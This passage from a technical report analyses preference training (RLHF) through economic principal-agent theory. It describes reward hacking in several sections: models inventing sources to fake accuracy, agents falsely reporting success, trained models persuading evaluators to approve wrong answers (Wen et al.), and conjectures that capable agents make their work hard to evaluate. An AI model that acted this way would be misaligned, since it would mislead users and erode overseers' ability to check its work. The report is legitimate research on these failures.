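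A heavier KL penalty shrinks both changes by the same proportion, so every unit gained in attribute 1 still comes with a loss of half a unit in attribute 2. In this example, attribute 2 falls unless its pay rate is at least half that of attribute 1, so a reward that gives accuracy some positive weight can still make a model less accurate.

With three or more attributes, C12 depends on the correlation between attributes 1 and 2 when all the others are held fixed, so "substitutes" no longer simply means "negatively correlated". But if only attribute 1 is rewarded, the ordinary covariance between the two still determines which way attribute 2 moves.

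Real attributes are not Gaussian, since a factual answer is often just right or wrong and no answer is shorter than zero words. For such attributes, the formula is an approximation that holds when optimization is weak. It also treats each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on one can change the answers to others. Shapira and colleagues mention limited model capacity among the things their idealization leaves out.

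The derivation also does not explain why S has the values it does. One reference model may pad its answers when it lacks the facts, while another may write longer answers when it has more of the facts. The economic term C12 adds no information beyond S, but developers can use it to see what to measure.

### Objections to treating training as employment

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, only the pay rates direct a worker's effort. The fixed sum keeps the worker in the job and divides the gains. The economist Robin Hanson wrote in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that "an agent is someone you pay to assist you," but a language model receives no money and can't quit. Preference training has pay rates and needs no fixed sum, since adding 100 to the reward of every answer would leave the trained model the same.

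In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson expect AI systems to work for people by default, and suggest replacing the wage in economic models with something else an AI system might care about, such as computing power. That may suit a future system that wants resources for its own purposes. Preference training needs no substitute for the wage, because training raises the reward whether or not the model wants anything.

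The absence of wages does affect the formula for the best pay rate. An employer has to compensate a worker for C, so the formula weighs the value of the work against that cost. Developers don't have to compensate a model for KL divergence, and they penalize it for other reasons, such as keeping training stable or making flaws in the reward harder to exploit. The equations for how effort responds to pay still apply to training, but the formula for the best rate applies only if developers regard distance from the reference model as a real loss, weighted by β.

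A model's lack of risk aversion matters less, because the equations for how effort responds to pay don't contain r, the worker's dislike of risk. Without risk aversion, uncertain pay is no longer a burden, so the economic reason for paying less for noisily measured work disappears. Noise still lowers the reward in RLHF, but for a different reason. If raters often fail to notice factual errors, accuracy has less influence on their choices, and the fitted reward gives it less weight. An employer in the economic model can see the measurement problem and adjust the other pay rates in response, but fitting a reward model makes no such adjustment.

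The economic model uses only the size of the cost and how it changes with effort, so the cost can be a number in a formula, such as KL divergence, as well as something felt, such as a teacher's tiredness. Wang and Huang rely on Milton Friedman's argument that a model is valid if it predicts behaviour, whether or not anyone really maximizes what the model assumes. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a principal-agent model of AI assistants, likewise does not interpret its parameters as feelings. Preference training with a KL penalty fits the economic model more literally, because the training algorithm really does trade reward against the KL cost. The language model does not do this maximizing when it answers a user.

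The most serious objection to this mapping is that a bonus gives a worker with fixed preferences a reason to act differently, whereas training changes the language model itself. In the economic model, the worker returns to the old division of effort when the bonus ends. A trained language model keeps its new behaviour after deployment, when nothing is scoring its answers. The mapping can still hold for a single training run, because Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker chooses efforts only once, and the trained model's behaviour corresponds to that choice.

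A worker who gets the same bonus two years running works equally hard in both years, but a model trained repeatedly on the same reward moves further from its original behaviour with every round. Suppose developers train a model, make the result their new reference model, and train again with the same reward and the same β. By the exact solution, the two rounds together have the same effect as one round at 2β. So anyone applying the mapping to a recipe with many rounds has to measure S again each time the reference model changes.

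Carlier and Davidson also warn that principal-agent models are brittle, meaning their conclusions can depend heavily on details of the assumptions. In the multitask model, for example, changing the sign of C12 turns crowding out into its opposite. Developers can at least estimate that sign in training, but only for the attributes they have thought to measure, and their results will depend on how they define each one.

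### Neglecting a quality and faking it

Multitask theory is best known for describing neglect, in which a worker does more of what earns pay and less of something else. Holmstrom and Milgrom's framework also covers manipulation, in which the worker raises the measured result without doing more of the work it is supposed to measure. Their example is manipulating accounting figures. When raters can judge only layout, a model that really improves its layout but becomes less accurate has neglected accuracy. If raters try to reward accuracy but judge it by outward signs, a model may produce those signs without being more accurate, for instance by citing sources that do not exist.

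In the Gaussian model, manipulation is an additional attribute that earns reward but has no value, like the inflated figures in Holmström's example. Suppose a reward meant to measure accuracy is q1 + q2, where q1 is real accuracy and q2 is false support such as invented sources. If both have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, training raises them equally, as Holmström's worker split his effort. Suppose instead that false support has a variance of 4 and a covariance of −1.2 with accuracy, because the reference model tends to invent sources when it can't answer correctly. Training at β = 0.5 then raises false support by 1.4 and lowers accuracy by 0.1, so the reward rises by 1.3.

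Lower pay does not always prevent manipulation. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, an AI agent reports whether it has succeeded at a task, and a false report costs it nothing. If nobody verifies the outcome, even the smallest bonus for success makes it best for the agent to always claim success. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider manipulation that uses up resources. The employer should then weaken incentives until the waste balances the gain in real work. Preference training is closer to their case, because a shift towards invented sources has a cost in KL divergence, though the cost is low if the reference model often invents sources anyway.

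Manipulation is also harder to forecast. A few hundred answers from the reference model may be enough to show how accuracy varies with layout, but a trick that appears in one answer in a million will almost certainly be missing from the sample. Strong optimization can still make it common. If all other answers to a prompt earned the same reward, the trick would need a reward about 14 points higher to appear in half of the trained model's answers at β = 1, and less than 5 points higher at β = 3.

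## Formal models that carry the multitask argument over to AI training

Models of AI systems build in a trade-off between tasks in different ways, such as a KL penalty, a limit on which states of the world are possible, or a fixed supply of effort. Their predictions depend heavily on which one they use.

### Why rewards have gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield made the multitask argument in words, starting from why contracts are incomplete. Nobody can foresee every contingency, drafting takes effort, and courts cannot verify some outcomes. Designers of AI systems have similar difficulties. They overlook side effects, stop refining a reward when the engineering gets too expensive, and care about things that no known technique can turn into a reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should look for the best incomplete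 reward.

They take from Holmstrom and Milgrom the advice to reward the measurable task less than is technically possible, or not at all. In their self-driving car example, a weaker reward for speed may give an unreliable reward for cooperative driving more influence. This advice assumes that the tasks are substitutes.

They also suggest a counterpart to selling the business to the worker. A system that tags photographs on a social network could earn reward for the network's size and advertising revenue, and lose reward for bad publicity, because offensive tags would probably reduce size and revenue and cause bad publicity.

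### When an omission becomes arbitrarily costly

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, presented at NeurIPS 2020, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned part of this argument into theorems. In their model, a person's utility, U, rises with each of L attributes of the world. The possible states s are those that satisfy a constraint, G(s) ≤ 0. G also rises with every attribute, so once the constraint binds, increasing one attribute requires reducing another. Each attribute has a minimum value. A robot is given an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and it maximizes that objective.

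If the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the robot's objective omits ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the resources this frees to raise an attribute that the objective includes. This isn't necessarily a disaster, because the lowest values may be tolerable.

The main theorem identifies when it is a disaster. For any level of utility, however low, the person ends up at or below that level if two conditions hold:

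- The states that are possible and better than any given level of utility form a compact set. Roughly, no attribute can keep rising or falling forever without the state becoming either impossible or worse than that level.
- At least one unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor.

The result then holds regardless of which attributes the objective includes or which path the robot takes. Compactness is also necessary, because without it, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct an incomplete objective that the robot pursues to the limit while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

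They give a sufficient condition for compactness. U and G must each be a sum of separate terms for the attributes, and the slope of G must stay above some positive number. An attribute's sensitivity, (∂U/∂s) / (∂G/∂s), is the utility gained per unit of the constraint used up. Sensitivity must never increase as the attribute rises, and must approach zero.

A small example meets all these conditions. Let utility be 2 − exp(−s1) − exp(−s2), let s1 + s2 be at most zero, and let both attributes start at zero, where utility is also zero. A robot that raises only s1 has to lower s2. Utility is −1.1 when s1 reaches 1 and −18.1 when it reaches 3. If s2 had a floor of −1, utility would stop falling at −1.1. If utility were s1 + s2, the robot could move any amount from one attribute to the other without making the person worse off, because utility's sensitivity to each attribute would never change.

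Whether total value rises or falls depends on the starting point too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a recommender system whose designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. If the system maximizes only the sum of the first two, those end at about 7.1 each and the others at zero, for a total of 14.1. A system that started at 1, 1, 7 and 7 would lose 1.9. But one that started at 3 on every attribute would gain 2.1, because it started below the limit.

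Besides a comfortable floor, two changes to the model stop the result from holding. First, if the robot keeps every attribute the objective leaves out at its starting level, any rise in a suitably chosen objective is an equal rise in utility. Second, the person can keep replacing the objective with one that includes the attributes with the highest current sensitivity. This works only if the robot moves slowly enough between updates and never lowers an omitted attribute without a gain elsewhere. If the robot may waste resources, the policy with the best worst case is to switch it off immediately.

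These theorems concern diversion because they compare the outcome with the starting state. They describe RLHF imperfectly because the robot can move any distance from that state without penalty, whereas training with a KL penalty stops at a finite distance. The theorems are therefore closest to the case in which the weight on the penalty, 1/β, shrinks to zero.

### A fixed supply of effort

Wang and Huang's model stays closer to Holmstrom and Milgrom's. It has five axioms: quality has N attributes, the evaluation covers only K of them, training makes the agent's behaviour respond to the evaluation, the agent has a fixed budget of effort, and the number of attributes grows rapidly as tools interact. The last axiom matters only for agents that use tools. Wang and Huang propose several experiments but report none.

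The agent divides its effort according to the effective weight of each attribute. For an attribute that the evaluation covers,

effective weight = λ × pay rate + (1 − λ) × true weight

An attribute's true weight is its value to the people who commissioned the system. The number λ (unrelated to any KL penalty) is the share of the agent's objective that comes from the reward. The rest, 1 − λ, is how far the agent has come to value what those people value. An attribute outside the evaluation earns no reward, so its effective weight is only (1 − λ) × true weight. Effort on every attribute has diminishing returns.

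By Proposition 1, the agent puts too little effort into every attribute that the evaluation leaves out. This follows from what Wang and Huang call the distortion index, D, which is an attribute's effective weight divided by its true weight. D equals 1 − λ for an unmeasured attribute and is higher for a measured attribute with a positive pay rate. The agent would divide its effort ideally if D were the same for every attribute. Because D is lowest for the unmeasured attributes, the agent shifts effort away from them.

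### What the distortion index can predict

Wang and Huang make a stronger claim about D in their Corollary 1(b), that the agent puts more than the ideal effort into an attribute if D is above 1. The following counterexample and the other calculations below are not from their paper. Let effort e produce √e of each attribute, let every true weight be 1, and let λ be ½.

| Attribute | Pay rate | D | Share of effort | Ideal share |
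|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (measured) | 1.2 | 1.1 | 4.6% | 33.3% |
| 2 (measured) | 9 | 5 | 94.5% | 33.3% |
| 3 (unmeasured) | none | 0.5 | 0.9% | 33.3% |

With this production function, effort is proportional to the square of the effective weight, which gives relative efforts of 1.21, 25 and 0.25. Although attribute 1 has a D above 1, it receives less than a seventh of its ideal share of effort because attribute 2 has a much larger effective weight.

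The correct threshold depends on all the attributes together. At the agent's optimum, one more unit of effort has the same value, p, whichever attribute it goes to. Let p* be the corresponding value in the ideal allocation. An attribute gets more than its ideal effort exactly when its D is greater than p/p*. Here p/p* is 2.97, and only attribute 2 has a higher D. The threshold always lies between the lowest and highest values of D, so Proposition 1 still holds. As long as no pay rate is negative, an unmeasured attribute has the lowest possible D and never gets more than its ideal effort.

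Corollary 1(b) does work in one of Wang and Huang's own examples, where raters struggle to tell correct but uncomfortable answers from wrong but pleasing ones, so the reward overvalues user satisfaction relative to accuracy. With only those two attributes, the one with the higher D must get too much effort and the other too little. Their example of length is less successful, because the index makes sense only for attributes that people want more of. They give length a D above 1 when the people commissioning the system prefer conciseness, but the true weight of length would then be negative, and so would D at any substantial pay rate.

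Under Corollary 1(a), an attribute with a higher D should get more effort, but this requires equal true weights. Suppose one attribute has a true weight of 4 and a D of 1, while another has a true weight of 1 and a D of 2. With the same production function, their effective weights are 4 and 2, and they receive 80 and 20 percent of the effort, so the attribute with the lower D gets four times as much. Wang and Huang's proof assumes symmetric attributes, but their procedure for finding weaknesses before deployment has developers estimate a separate true weight for each attribute and then rank all the attributes by D. In this example, the ranking still reflects effort relative to the ideal, since the second attribute gets 3.4 times its ideal share and the first gets 0.85 times.

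### Too little compared with what?

In Proposition 1, underinvestment means devoting less effort to an attribute than the ideal allocation would. The formal model includes no reference model. Suppose the system in the table devoted 0.5 percent of its effort to attribute 3 before training. Training then nearly doubled that share, but Proposition 1 still counts the attribute as neglected. If the share had been 20 percent before training, training would have diverted effort away from the attribute. Proposition 1 implies diversion only if the reference model gave the attribute more effort than the trained model does, for example because the reference model already divided its effort ideally.

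Because the budget is fixed, the agent has to take effort from all the other attributes when the pay rate of one rises. This makes every two attributes substitutes by assumption, whereas Holmstrom and Milgrom left that question open. The model cannot produce the other cases in the economic theory, where unpaid work stays the same or increases.

Wang and Huang acknowledge that effort on one attribute may improve another, and argue that this only weakens underinvestment, but it can also turn it into overinvestment. Suppose checking sources improves both an answer's citations, which the evaluation covers, and its accuracy, which it does not. If the reward heavily overvalues citations, the agent may check sources so much that it raises accuracy above its ideal level and neglects something else.

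*Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, presents a related model that does not assume a fixed budget and reaches a weaker conclusion. It studies companies that train their models to do well on published benchmarks. An evaluator announces how it will score models, and a developer then chooses the model with the best expected score. They prove that if the evaluator does not know every task that matters to society, then for any fixed, published set of tests, there is some collection of tasks, with some weighting of their importance, for which the developer's choice falls short of the best outcome. Training for the published tasks could still produce the best model for the rest in some cases, for example if the tasks were complements.

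### Estimating D for a real reward model

Even a corrected index requires reliable estimates of how strongly each attribute is rewarded. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents software for examining the internal workings of reward models, including a "distortion index" that Nadaf attributes to Wang and Huang. His version scores how poorly a set of tests covers each attribute, so an unmeasured attribute scores high, whereas in Wang and Huang's model it has the lowest D. Nadaf proposes to test whether his index predicts which attribute deteriorates in training, but has not yet done so.

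His results for Skywork, a publicly available reward model, suggest that pay rates can be hard to measure. He took six concepts, found a direction in the network's internal activity for each one, and measured how the reward changed when he pushed the activity in that direction. Agreement raised the reward most, followed by verbosity. But when he compared pairs of finished answers, Skywork scored flattering agreement with a false claim below an honest correction, and longer versions below shorter ones. These comparisons used only two and three pairs, respectively, and agreement is not the same as flattery. Still, a developer could estimate a positive pay rate for an attribute with one method and a negative rate with the other.

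### Agents with more tools

Wang and Huang's Proposition 2 extends the argument to agents that use tools, such as a web browser or a database. If T is the number of tools, they assume that the number of attributes is at least

T + α × T(T − 1)/2

where α is a positive constant and T(T − 1)/2 is the number of pairs of tools. Connecting another tool costs about the same each time, but testing it with all the existing tools costs more as their number grows. Suppose α is 1 and developers can afford to evaluate five attributes per tool. With 10 tools, they cover 50 of 55 attributes, or 91 percent. With 100 tools, they cover 500 of 5,050, or 10 percent. Coverage falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools.

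The arithmetic is right, but it gives every attribute equal weight and depends on the assumption that a constant share of all pairs interact in ways that matter. If each new tool interacts with only a few others, the number of attributes grows in proportion to the number of tools, and evaluation can keep up.

One objection is that a single reward model could judge everything an agent does at once. Wang and Huang reply that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, however large the reward model is. But the agent in their own model also maximizes a single sum. If one score rewarded all N attributes in proportion to their true weights, every D would be equal and the agent would choose the ideal allocation. The difficulty is getting the weights right, and extra scores help only if they improve them.

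Wang and Huang also infer that the harm from reward hacking grows without bound as coverage falls. This does not follow under their own measure of loss, the value of the ideal outcome minus that of the actual one. Suppose there are ten attributes with true weights of 1, the same production function as before, λ of ½, and a reward rate of 1 for each measured attribute. The loss is 5.7 percent of the ideal value if the evaluation covers three attributes, but only 3.5 percent if it covers one, because most of the effort then goes to the nine unmeasured attributes and is split equally among them. With λ at 1, so that the agent responds only to the reward, the same drop in coverage raises the loss from 45 to 68 percent. Whether more tools do more harm therefore depends on how much of the agent's behaviour the reward controls, which Wang and Huang do not estimate for any real system.

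They go further in two conjectures about very capable agents. They suggest that beyond some level of capability, an agent gains more by making its work hard to evaluate than by improving it, so greater capability could make the outcome worse for the people it works for. They call these conjectures because the proof is incomplete and requires stronger assumptions than the five axioms.

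## What raters and reward models fail to measure

Wang and Huang sort attributes into those an evaluation covers and those it leaves out. The division is less sharp in preference training, because the rater reads the whole answer and the reward model takes all of it as input, so any attribute can influence the score. The influence of accuracy depends on whether raters notice errors, how much those errors affect their choice, and what the reward model can learn from many such choices.

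### What raters notice

A rater has limited time and often limited knowledge of the subject. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how much this matters. They hired crowdworkers to mark errors in news summaries, product descriptions and explanations of everyday tasks written by five language models of the time. They asked the workers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but paid £0.60 for checking two outputs. The median worker earned over £13 an hour, so checking a pair typically took less than three minutes.

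Hosking and colleagues also varied the tone of the answers by telling the models to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. The raters did not see this instruction. The researchers then checked 300 of the answers themselves and treated their findings as expert judgements. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which the raters and the researchers each found a factual error.

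| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Among answers written without an instruction about tone, experts found factual errors in almost five times as many as crowdworkers did. Among authoritative answers, they found errors in eleven times as many. Crowdworkers found the most errors in the cautious answers, where experts found the fewest. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be false.

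The expert figures are rough. The study had five conditions, counting two others that varied how complex the language was. If each contributed 60 answers, the rise from 20.3 to 24.6 percent is two or three answers. The experts also knew what they were testing. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap as wide as the one between 2.2 and 24.6 percent.

### From several judgements to one choice

Even an error that a rater notices may have little effect on the overall score. Hosking and colleagues had a separate group of crowdworkers score 900 answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A regression of these scores on the marked errors showed that refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source text lowered it much less. The regression covers only errors that crowdworkers marked, so the average factual error, which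 most of them missed, may have lowered the score even less. Mistaken markings, however, would make the effect of factual errors look smaller than it was.

Asking for separate scores doesn't fully solve this, because a bad overall impression affects how raters judge the details. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed raters an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters marked more factual errors in these answers, even though being off topic doesn't make an answer less true. Raters' overall scores also followed nearly every type of error more closely when they went through the list of errors first.

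*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) compared a person's comments on ableist language with an AI system's. Participants rated how far they agreed with each sentence, and the average ratings for spotting the language, explaining the problem and correcting it were nearly the same for both. But when participants had to name the annotator they preferred, 43.9 percent chose the AI and 23.4 percent the person, mostly because of the AI's style and structure. A reward model fitted only to those final choices would learn that the AI's comments were better, but not that people found the substance of both about equally good.

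Some developers collect reasons along with choices. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) presents a public dataset of comparisons in which raters justified each preference in one or two sentences. It counts words such as "accurate" in these justifications to see which attributes raters mentioned. An earlier version of the dataset had no length limit, and its justifications were more than twice as long and mentioned every attribute more often. The counts therefore partly reflect how much raters were allowed to write.

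### How fitting a reward model sets the weights

Accuracy earns less reward when fewer raters check it. Suppose only one of two otherwise identical answers is accurate. Raters who check pick the accurate answer 90 percent of the time, and the rest pick at random. If every rater checks, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the accurate answer ln(90/10), or 2.20, more units of reward than the other. If one rater in five checks, the accurate answer wins 58 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5), and the difference falls to ln(58/42), or 0.32.

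In the earlier example, 100 extra words were worth 0.41, so a reward model fitted to both kinds of choice would give more reward for those words than for being right, even if no rater thought length mattered more. Collecting more comparisons would not help, because it would only estimate the 58 percent more precisely.

Now suppose that the inaccurate answer sounds more confident, and that raters who don't check pick the confident answer 65 percent of the time. The accurate answer then wins only 46 percent of comparisons (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.35), and its reward is 0.16 lower than the inaccurate answer's. Accuracy still raises the reward in this example, but confidence raises it more.

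In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a task that nobody can measure earns no reward. A reward model seldom gives an attribute zero weight, but the weight can be too small, too large or of the wrong sign. A few careful raters are enough to give accuracy some weight, and accuracy can also be rewarded indirectly, through features that tend to accompany it. If the accurate answers in the training data often cite page numbers, the reward model may learn to favour page numbers, which rewards accuracy only as long as the two go together. Reward models do rely on formatting and tone, and raters' preference for agreement can affect the reward in the same way.

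Under the covariance condition of Shapira and colleagues, accuracy may fall even if it has a small positive weight. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, a model trained with RLHF, gave answers that sounded more assertive than those of other models that raters scored equally highly. This may be an effect of rewarding confidence, but they call the evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

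### Training against hurried raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judged models' output before and after the models were trained with RLHF. It used two small models, each with about 7 billion weights. One answered two-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers. They could read the passage and had 3 minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had 10 minutes per program and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

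Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model with two different rewards, one from a model fitted to human judgements of similar arguments and the other from a model fitted to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two language models. For programming, they designed the reward to imitate human evaluation. People in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest of the benchmark's tests, of which there were 34 on average. Evaluators' verdicts correlated more strongly with this reward (0.59) than with whether the program passed every test (0.49).

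| Setting | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only the problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first setting, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes for the questions and slightly more time than before on the programs, so they had not become careless.

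Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which discusses the result for the Chatbot Arena reward, puts the change at −1.8 points, too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 250 questions. In this report's terms, that is non-improvement rather than diversion. The training did make the model more persuasive. When it defended a wrong answer, it invented more convincing evidence, quoted selectively from the passage and contradicted itself less.

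Readability is a better candidate for diversion, because training did not reward it and it got worse. After training, the incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, which made errors harder to find by reading.

### A dispute over the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-ran part of the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious problems in the original code. During training, the reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage. The model being trained received only the beginning of the passage. GPT-4o compared the shortened passages with the originals and classified about 86 to 88 percent of them as lacking enough information to settle the question. The model therefore had little chance of finding the right answer, and the reward model could not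 have recognized a right answer.

They then gave both the full passage, which required a newer model with a longer context window, and had the model reason before answering. In the Chatbot Arena setting, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent as the reward increased. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators also work with limited information. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions this. Their own retest covered one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. A control run by Wen and colleagues also complicates the criticism, because correctness rose when they rewarded true correctness. If that run used the same shortened passages, the model had some room to improve.

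The criticism weakens the study as evidence about crowding out. Crowding out means neglecting something one could have done, as when a teacher neglects writing to prepare students for an exam, but this model mostly lacked the means to answer correctly. The retest fits the multitask account at least as well as the original result does, since correctness rose once the reward model had the text it needed to judge the answers. The criticism weakens the findings about evaluators less, because they had the whole passage and a reason to be careful but still approved about two-thirds of the trained model's wrong answers. The study can no longer show how often ordinary RLHF produces such persuasive errors.

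The programming results have a milder form of the same problem. According to Chandna and colleagues, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may favour dense code, so the loss of readability could have come from the limit instead of the reward.

### Expert and AI raters since 2025

Hosking and colleagues' raters agreed least about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) and most about refusals (0.94). Newer studies do not show a consistent order. In *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in AI judges, human raters agreed on correctness 90 percent of the time and on helpfulness 68 percent. Correcting for chance agreement reverses the order, with 0.31 for correctness and 0.47 for helpfulness. Corrected agreement on faithfulness to a source text was only 0.15. Raw and corrected agreement on correctness differ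 so much because nearly all the answers received high marks, and two raters who each approved 95 percent of answers at random would agree 90.5 percent of the time.

In other studies, raters agreed more about facts than about taste. Raters in *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation* (2026) agreed more about how well a reply corrected false claims than about its other qualities, although agreement was only fair (0.35 after correcting for chance). For *RAGing Against Misogyny* (2026), two of the researchers judged AI explanations of misogynistic language. After discussing their disagreements and rating the disputed cases again, they agreed more about faithfulness (0.42 to 0.71) than about which explanation was better overall (0.29 to 0.33). Experts who compared long research reports for *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch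 Report Generation* (2026) agreed more in law (0.50) and science (0.48) than in the arts (0.35).

How hard accuracy is to measure therefore depends on what the rater knows, what they can check against and how narrow the question is, so it is not always the hardest attribute. Agreement among raters is also a poor substitute for checking answers against the truth, because raters who all trust a confident tone will agree even when a confident answer is wrong.

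Expert raters do better than crowdworkers where researchers have compared them, but asking people whether they are experts is not a reliable way to find them. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), local students were right 80.8 percent of the time on a task about the meaning of "they", compared with 68.5 percent for crowdworkers who called themselves experts in English and 69.0 percent for other crowdworkers. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowdworkers gave higher average scores than experts on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy.

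AI raters have probably narrowed the gap most for errors that are easy to see. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24 percent of the crowdworkers passed a simple attention check that two AI models both passed, but the models were less reliable on subtler errors. According to the literature review in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026), AI raters match or beat crowdworkers on many fairly objective tasks but struggle in specialized fields. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) checked a sample of the errors that reasoning models had marked in texts and judged only 56.4 percent of the markings completely correct.

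None of these studies repeats Hosking and colleagues' test of whether a confident tone hides factual errors, so they cannot show how far that gap has closed. AI raters are also hardest to validate on the tasks where better measurement matters most. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that AI raters agree less with people on tasks where people agree less with each other. An AI rater might be more accurate than people on those tasks, but comparing its ratings with theirs would not reveal this.

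## Length bias

If preference training rewards what is easy to measure, longer answers should be among the first signs, because length is easy to judge. Models trained on preferences do tend to write more, but it is harder to establish whether other qualities decline as a result.

### How much of the reward came from length

Singhal and colleagues ran three experiments, all on models with 7 billion weights. The growth from 100 to 230 tokens described earlier came from the experiment on WebGPT, a dataset of about 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to open-ended questions. The second dataset, Stack, has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions, with readers' upvotes used in place of raters' judgments. The third, RLCD, has 40,000 pairs of assistant replies written by a language model, which was prompted to make one reply in each pair worse.

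To separate longer answers from better ones, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each band. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

The formula gives the highest reward to answers of a target length, L, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A further comparison used the longest of eight answers from the reference model.

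| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, before and after ordinary training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Wins against reference model: ordinary training | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against reference model: length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Wins against reference model: longest of eight | 48% | 57% | 52% |

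On WebGPT, almost all of the extra reward came from longer answers. The 2.0 percent share attributed to other changes is a rough estimate, because few answers from before and after training fell into the same length bands. In a run with a heavier KL penalty, answers stayed closer to their original lengths and the share was 15.1 percent. Stack's share may be high partly because its reference model already wrote answers close to the maximum length, leaving little room for longer ones.

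The length-only reward did about as well as the learned reward models, although it did not measure accuracy or relevance. A panel of twelve simulated annotators built on OpenAI models judged the answers, and Singhal and colleagues warn that it may favour long ones. But length did not fully determine the results. On WebGPT, the model trained with the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56 percent of comparisons, while the longest-of-eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48 percent.

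The researchers suspect that the KL penalty made the difference. Repetitive padding is unlikely under the reference model, so the penalty pushes the model toward more natural ways to write at length, such as adding description. When they removed the penalty, the length-only win rate dropped to 53 percent on WebGPT and 51 percent on RLCD, but barely changed on Stack.

### From a slight preference to a much longer answer

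The people who compared WebGPT answers chose the longer one only slightly more often than not, 55.7 percent of the time. The figure was 59.6 percent for Stack and 63.1 percent for RLCD. Yet when the WebGPT reward model scored eight answers to the same question, its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length.

A correlation that high means that little besides length affected the score, though each extra word may have raised it only slightly. Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models' predictions for each pair during training and found that for most pairs the models never became confident about which answer was better. When they did become confident, they usually favoured the longer answer, and most of their confident mistakes came from doing so. The raters' other reasons were apparently too hard to learn from these data, so the models learned length instead.

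Strong optimization magnifies such a preference, as in the earlier example with two answers. Suppose the reward reflects only the raters' preference for length on WebGPT. In a typical pair, the longer answer's reward is then higher by ln(55.7/44.3), or 0.23. The WebGPT run used a β of 25. With that value, the ideal trained model multiplies the odds of the longer answer by exp(25 × 0.23), or roughly 300.

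Whether preference training lengthens answers depends on the reward. Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness. Its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, probably because refusals are short and harmless, and training on it did not make answers longer. The covariance theorem predicts that the effect on length depends on the sign of this correlation.

### Attempts to stop the growth

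Some remedies changed the training but left the reward model alone. Lowering β from 25 to about 8 cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120. But the reward reached only −0.06, whereas ordinary training raised it from −0.45 to 0.25, and the simulated judge preferred the ordinary model's answers 55 percent of the time. The same change did not shorten answers on RLCD. On WebGPT, leaving overlong answers out of training had similar results to lowering β. Subtracting a length penalty stopped the reward from rising on WebGPT and Stack. In every run that raised the reward, answers were still longer than the reference model's, and the reward was lower than after ordinary training.

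Changing the comparisons sometimes worked better. The researchers balanced each dataset by discarding pairs until, at every difference in length, the longer answer won as often as it lost. On Stack, the trained model then averaged 148 tokens, compared with the reference model's 203, and the judge preferred its answers to the ordinary model's 57 percent of the time. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model predicted raters' choices only 52.6 percent of the time, barely better than chance. On RLCD, its scores still had a correlation of 0.62 with length.

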